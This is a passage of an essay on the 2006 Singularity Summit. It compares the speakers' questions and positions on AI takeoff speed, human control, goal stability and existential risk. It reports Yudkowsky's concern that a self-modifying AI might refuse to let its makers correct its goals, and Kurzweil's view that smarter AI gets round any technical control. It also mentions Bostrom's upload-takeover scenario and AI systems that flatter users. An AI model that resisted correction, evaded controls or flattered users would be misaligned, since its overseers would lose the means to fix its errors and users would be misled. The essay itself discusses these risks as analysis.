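More's earlier worry that wisdom may lag behind intelligence barely appears in these recent sources. Culture and institutions still come up, but mostly as things that slow the adoption of technology. He comes closest to the earlier worry when he complains, as Stellar Moments reports, that AI systems flatter their users and collect evidence for whatever the users already believe, because companies don't train the systems in critical thinking.

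In 1998 More favoured enhancing people, which was the route Yudkowsky distrusted least. Yudkowsky had some hope for it because many humans start out friendly, and others can check whether they stay that way as they become smarter. But Mindplex describes Yudkowsky as sceptical about merging with AI, and he wanted a treaty banning anyone from building superintelligence.

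## How More's question differed from those of the other speakers

In the press release that Yudkowsky circulated, the organisers gave nine speakers a question each, and only More's was about how people themselves would develop. They asked Kurzweil how humans would stay in control, Peterson how to bring humanity and the biosphere through safely, and Yudkowsky how to shape the intelligence explosion for humanity's benefit. More was asking whether anyone would be fit to do these things, which the other three questions presuppose.

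However, speakers don't always answer the question advertised for their talk. Bostrom's talk, which survives as a full transcript, hardly addresses the question advertised for it. Notes, summaries and quotations give some idea of what Kurzweil, Yudkowsky, Hofstadter, McKibben and Thrun said. For Doctorow, Drexler, Peterson and Smart, the evidence is mostly titles and advance notices, which show what they planned to discuss but not what they concluded.

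### Kurzweil on speed and control

Kurzweil's question was whether the takeoff would be soft or hard, and how humans would stay in control. His forecasts in the press release imply a fairly soft takeoff, because they put about a decade between a machine passing the Turing test in 2029 and a vastly more intelligent civilisation in the 2040s.

At the summit he added some nearer dates. According to the reports that Fight Aging! collected, he expected a $1,000 personal computer to have the power of the human brain by 2020. He also expected that by the late 2020s artificial blood cells would let a person sit at the bottom of a swimming pool for an hour, and that within fifteen years life expectancy would be rising by a year every year.

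According to Dick Lepre's account on Daily Kos, Kurzweil reasoned that scanning would show within about twenty years how the brain works, that chips would keep getting faster, and that AI software would keep improving. Others who accepted the argument mostly thought his dates were too early. Kurzweil answered with the example of the Human Genome Project. Halfway through its fifteen-year schedule, the project was 1 percent finished, and the other 99 percent took five years. Lepre warned that his figures might be slightly off, but if they are right, the finished share grew about two and a half times every year.

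The genome example shows that early progress can be a poor guide to a finishing date. But sequencing a genome means repeating a known procedure many times over. Understanding the brain may not work that way, and improving people's judgment probably doesn't, because nobody can say what 1 percent of wisdom would be.

Kurzweil has kept to his date of 2029. Years later, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ray Kurzweil*, he said that AI experts had come to agree with it and that large language models already convinced some people, though he thought fifteen minutes was too short for a proper test.

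Kurzweil's answer on control comes from *The Singularity Is Near*, which Hibbard quoted in his message about the summit. Kurzweil wrote that no purely technical strategy could restrain AI, because greater intelligence would always find a way round it. But he expected AI to become "intimately embedded in our bodies and brains", so that "it will reflect our values because it will be us". In *Reinventing humanity*, a magazine article from spring 2006, he wrote that people would combine computers with their own brain power, meaning their knowledge, skills and even quirks of personality.

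Hibbard objected that some humans' values have led to much misery for others, so he feared what a few far more intelligent people would do if they stayed competitive.

Kurzweil may well be right about where an AI's values would come from, but that doesn't make those values any better than they are now. Suppose a landlord has an AI implant and none of his tenants do. He has ordinary human desires; he loves his children and likes to win. The AI reflects his values perfectly, and his tenants lose every negotiation. If character doesn't improve along with reasoning, merging with machines gives people more power to act on the character they already have.

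Kurzweil could reply that implants would become cheap and the tenants would soon have them too. That would reduce the inequality that worried Hibbard, but it would not make anyone less competitive. Hibbard's technical remedy was to design AI that does not want to harm humans, which doesn't help much in this case because the landlord is a human with implants rather than a designed AI.

### Yudkowsky on choosing goals in advance

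Yudkowsky called his talk "The Human Importance of the Intelligence Explosion". According to Documenting the Coming Singularity's *The Explosion of Intelligence* (2007), which summarises and excerpts the talk, he asked the audience to picture intelligence on a scale that starts with the lowest life forms, where all humans sit close together, instead of one that runs from low IQ to high IQ. He said people underrate intelligence because everyone they deal with is human. He then described Good's intelligence explosion and said, "It is the responsibility of this generation to shape the intelligence explosion."

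If he was right about the scale, studies of whether smarter people are wiser are poor evidence about superintelligence, because they cover only a small part of the range.

In the newspaper preview on the Center for Genetics and Society site, he said the outcome could be "very, very good" if people got it right and "very, very bad" if they got it wrong. Getting it right depended largely on the AI's goals. Yudkowsky (2007) said his work dealt with the stability of goals in an AI that modifies itself, so that its makers would have some idea of what would happen. He gave the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. If an AI protected its goals in the same way, its makers would have to get them right at the start, since it might later refuse to let them correct a mistake.

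Human character develops through habit, example and other people's complaints rather than starting with a finished set of goals, and people often wish they wanted different things. A man who is ashamed of his temper might gladly take a pill for it, but one who is proud of it would refuse, much as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill. This is a problem for the emotional enhancement that More favoured in his interview later that year, because the first people to choose it would probably be those who already had some of the wisdom it was supposed to give them.

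Yudkowsky wanted a machine's goals to last through every rewriting, while More, at least in the interview, wanted people to keep changing. Designers can, in principle, examine a machine's goals before they switch it on, but a mistake may be permanent. Although nobody can check beforehand how people will turn out, people can notice and correct their mistakes later.

### Bostrom on existential risks

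The organisers asked Bostrom whether superintelligence would help reduce or eliminate existential risks, such as the use of advanced nanotechnology in war. He had more or less answered this in his earlier paper on the ethics of advanced AI. If superintelligence came first, it might help people avoid the dangers of nanotechnology, but if nanotechnology came first, they would have to survive its risks and then those of superintelligence. At Stanford he talked mainly about the risks themselves.

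The transcript, *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007), contains his definition. An existential risk is one that could destroy intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He divided the possible disasters into four groups:

- **Bangs:** intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly.
- **Crunches:** human life goes on but permanently loses the chance to reach "post-humanity", his label for the flourishing that civilisation might one day attain.
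- **Shrieks:** civilisation attains post-humanity, but only a very narrow part of what is possible and desirable.
- **Whimpers:** civilisation attains post-humanity and then gradually loses nearly everything of value.

Bostrom discussed superintelligence mostly as a danger. He thought a badly programmed one could cause a bang, even in a soft takeoff. One of the shrieks he listed was a takeover by a single uploaded human mind that had been repeatedly enhanced. He said this would perhaps preserve "one little element of humanity", but "it should have been all of us".

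In that scenario, much would depend on whose mind it was. Steve Jurvetson, a venture capitalist who was due to help moderate a panel, joked in *Short Attention Span Theater* that regulators would insist on animal trials, so the first upload would probably be a primate, and hyperintelligence might begin with a "hedonistic bisexual sisterhood of bonobos". Both the joke and the importance of More's question depend on temperament surviving enhancement.

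Bostrom came closest to More's subject when he discussed whimpers. He warned that as people become better at modifying themselves, they might unwisely take a path they would never have chosen if they had seen where it led. Each small step could seem attractive, and the end could still be "totally dehumanized". Self-awareness would not be enough to prevent this. Someone who checked each change against their current values might approve all of them, because earlier changes had already altered those values.

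Bostrom also gave an example of emotion failing to keep pace with understanding, though he did not put it that way. Researchers asked people what they would pay to save birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000, so a hundredfold increase in the number of birds had almost no effect. Each person apparently saw only one of the three numbers, so nobody knowingly valued 200,000 birds at about the same as 2,000. Bostrom suspected that people neglect existential risks for a similar reason, since their concern does not grow with the number of lives at stake.

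Bostrom had once put the risk of existential disaster at 25 percent, and he quoted estimates of 30 percent over five centuries from the philosopher John Leslie and 50 percent over one century from the astronomer Martin Rees. He admitted that these numbers were to some extent guesses, and that people who think the risk is high are more likely to write books about it. He also said "we don't really know" what should be done. His tentative list of remedies included research on particular risks, institutions to study them, monitoring for pandemics and asteroids, and work on "Friendly AI", meaning AI that is safe for people.

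### Hofstadter and McKibben

In his talk, "Trying to muse rationally about the Singularity scenario", Hofstadter asked how likely it was that a vast network of "superminds" would eclipse or absorb humanity within a few decades. *Is the singularity near?* praised his call for rigour, which he seems to have aimed at both sides. Psybertron's *Ribo, Ribit, Robot, Rabbit, Reboot* describes him as sceptical of the short timescales and the talk of immortality, which damaged the idea's credibility, but also as worried that mainstream scientists were not taking its core seriously enough to look for good arguments against it. The blogger was unsure which year the talk came from, but the *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* includes Hofstadter only for the 2006 summit.

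Unlike Kurzweil, Hofstadter did not find absorption reassuring. In a later interview, quoted in Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future*, he said that a world with AI would be "too alien" for him and that Kurzweil's future "certainly would spell the end of human life". On this view, people could lose something important even if their successors were very wise. According to *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he also stopped thinking of the danger as remote and came to expect that AI would soon eclipse humans.

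The press release gave no question for McKibben. His title was "Being good enough", and he objected to people who hope to live forever. According to a live blogger quoted by Fight Aging!, he said people should aim to live instead. McKibben added that humans as a whole were less happy than fifty years earlier, and claimed that technology enthusiasts always answer that more is better.

The blogger replied that people can pursue both aims, and that the futurists the blogger knew cared as much about living now as about living forever. The blogger also accused McKibben of confusing cause with correlation. That criticism is fair if McKibben meant that technology had made people unhappy. But he could have made the weaker claim, which needs no proof of cause, that having more is not enough if people have much more than they had fifty years ago and are no happier. More's question raises the same doubt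 about intelligence, but McKibben wanted people to stop at good enough, while More hoped they would improve their emotions as well.

### The remaining speakers

Doctorow was to ask whether technology would serve people or control them. Boing Boing's *Singularity Summit at Stanford this Saturday* (2006) gives his subtitle as "How the copyright wars threaten technological progress". Drexler's question was whether productive nanosystems, very small machines that make things, would help to build more complex ones and so drive change ever faster. Christine Peterson, in *Reserve now for Summit with Drexler, Kurzweil, Hofstadter, Thiel, Jurvetson, etc*, promised to identify conditions for steering change in a way that works for humans and the biosphere. Smart also had no question in the press release, but his title referred to "Systems Theories of Accelerating Change". Thrun used his driverless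 car to show how far AI had come and said little about the singularity, although CNNMoney's *Readying a radical business plan* (2006) found it convincing that the car industry would feel the effects of AI first.

The table sets these questions beside More's. An empty cell means that the written record gives no clear answer.

| Speaker | Central question | Main worry | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
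| More | Will emotional and ethical capacities keep up with cognitive ones? | | | Press release |
| Kurzweil | How fast will the takeoff be, and how will humans stay in control? | Greater intelligence gets round any technical control | Merging with AI | Press release, reports of the talk, his book |
| Yudkowsky | How can people shape the intelligence explosion? | Getting it wrong | Stable, well-chosen goals | Passage from the talk, other statements |
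| Bostrom | What could permanently ruin humanity's future? | Extinction or lasting loss of potential | Research, institutions, monitoring | Transcript |
| Hofstadter | Will superminds eclipse or absorb humanity? | Scientists ignore the subject | More rigorous discussion | Press release, accounts of the talk |
| McKibben | Is more always better? | People chase immortality instead of living | A ban on radical technologies | Live blog, Hibbard |
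| Doctorow | Will technology serve or control people? | Copyright wars hold back progress | | Press release, his announcement |
| Drexler | Will nanosystems drive accelerating change? | | | Press release |
| Peterson | How can humanity and the biosphere come through safely? | | Finding the conditions for success now | Press release, her abstract |
| Smart | Which theories explain accelerating change? | | | Title |
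| Thrun | How does AI compare with human skill? | | | Press release, accounts of the talk |

### Criticisms of the programme

Hibbard complained that nobody on the programme would argue for government regulation of intelligent machines. He thought Kurzweil was too pessimistic about regulation and Yudkowsky was contemptuous of it. McKibben wanted a complete ban, which Hibbard considered politically impossible, and shameful because the technologies could greatly improve people's lives. Hibbard proposed regulation backed by a broad public movement, like those for the environment and consumer safety, with treaties to cover intelligent weapons.

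Hibbard had some hope that Bostrom would support regulating AI, but the transcript shows that he was right to doubt it. Bostrom recommended building "policy communities" and did not propose regulation. He even listed a misguided world government among the possible causes of a crunch, though he added that this was no argument against international government in general. Yudkowsky moved furthest from the position Hibbard attributed to him, later calling for a treaty against building superintelligence.

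Hibbard most wanted James Hughes to speak, and the organisers invited him the following year, though it is unknown whether Hibbard's message had anything to do with the invitation. In *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, Hughes (2007) thought that self-willed machine minds were very likely within fifty years and that people would have to take steps to stop them from threatening everyone else. Hibbard also suggested inviting the Dalai Lama, as an ethical rather than a religious leader. The Dalai Lama would have been well placed to discuss More's question.

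The other criticism came from LaBlogga and covered how the speakers worked as well as what they believed. LaBlogga saw a lack of common vocabulary and a bias against action among the theorists, and recommended regular workshops, run like engineering committees, to draw up a technology roadmap. Such workshops could have settled what people meant by "singularity" or "takeoff". Agreeing on "post-humanity" would have been harder, because Bostrom used the word for a future that it would be a catastrophe to miss, while Hofstadter thought Kurzweil's version of that future would be the end of human life.
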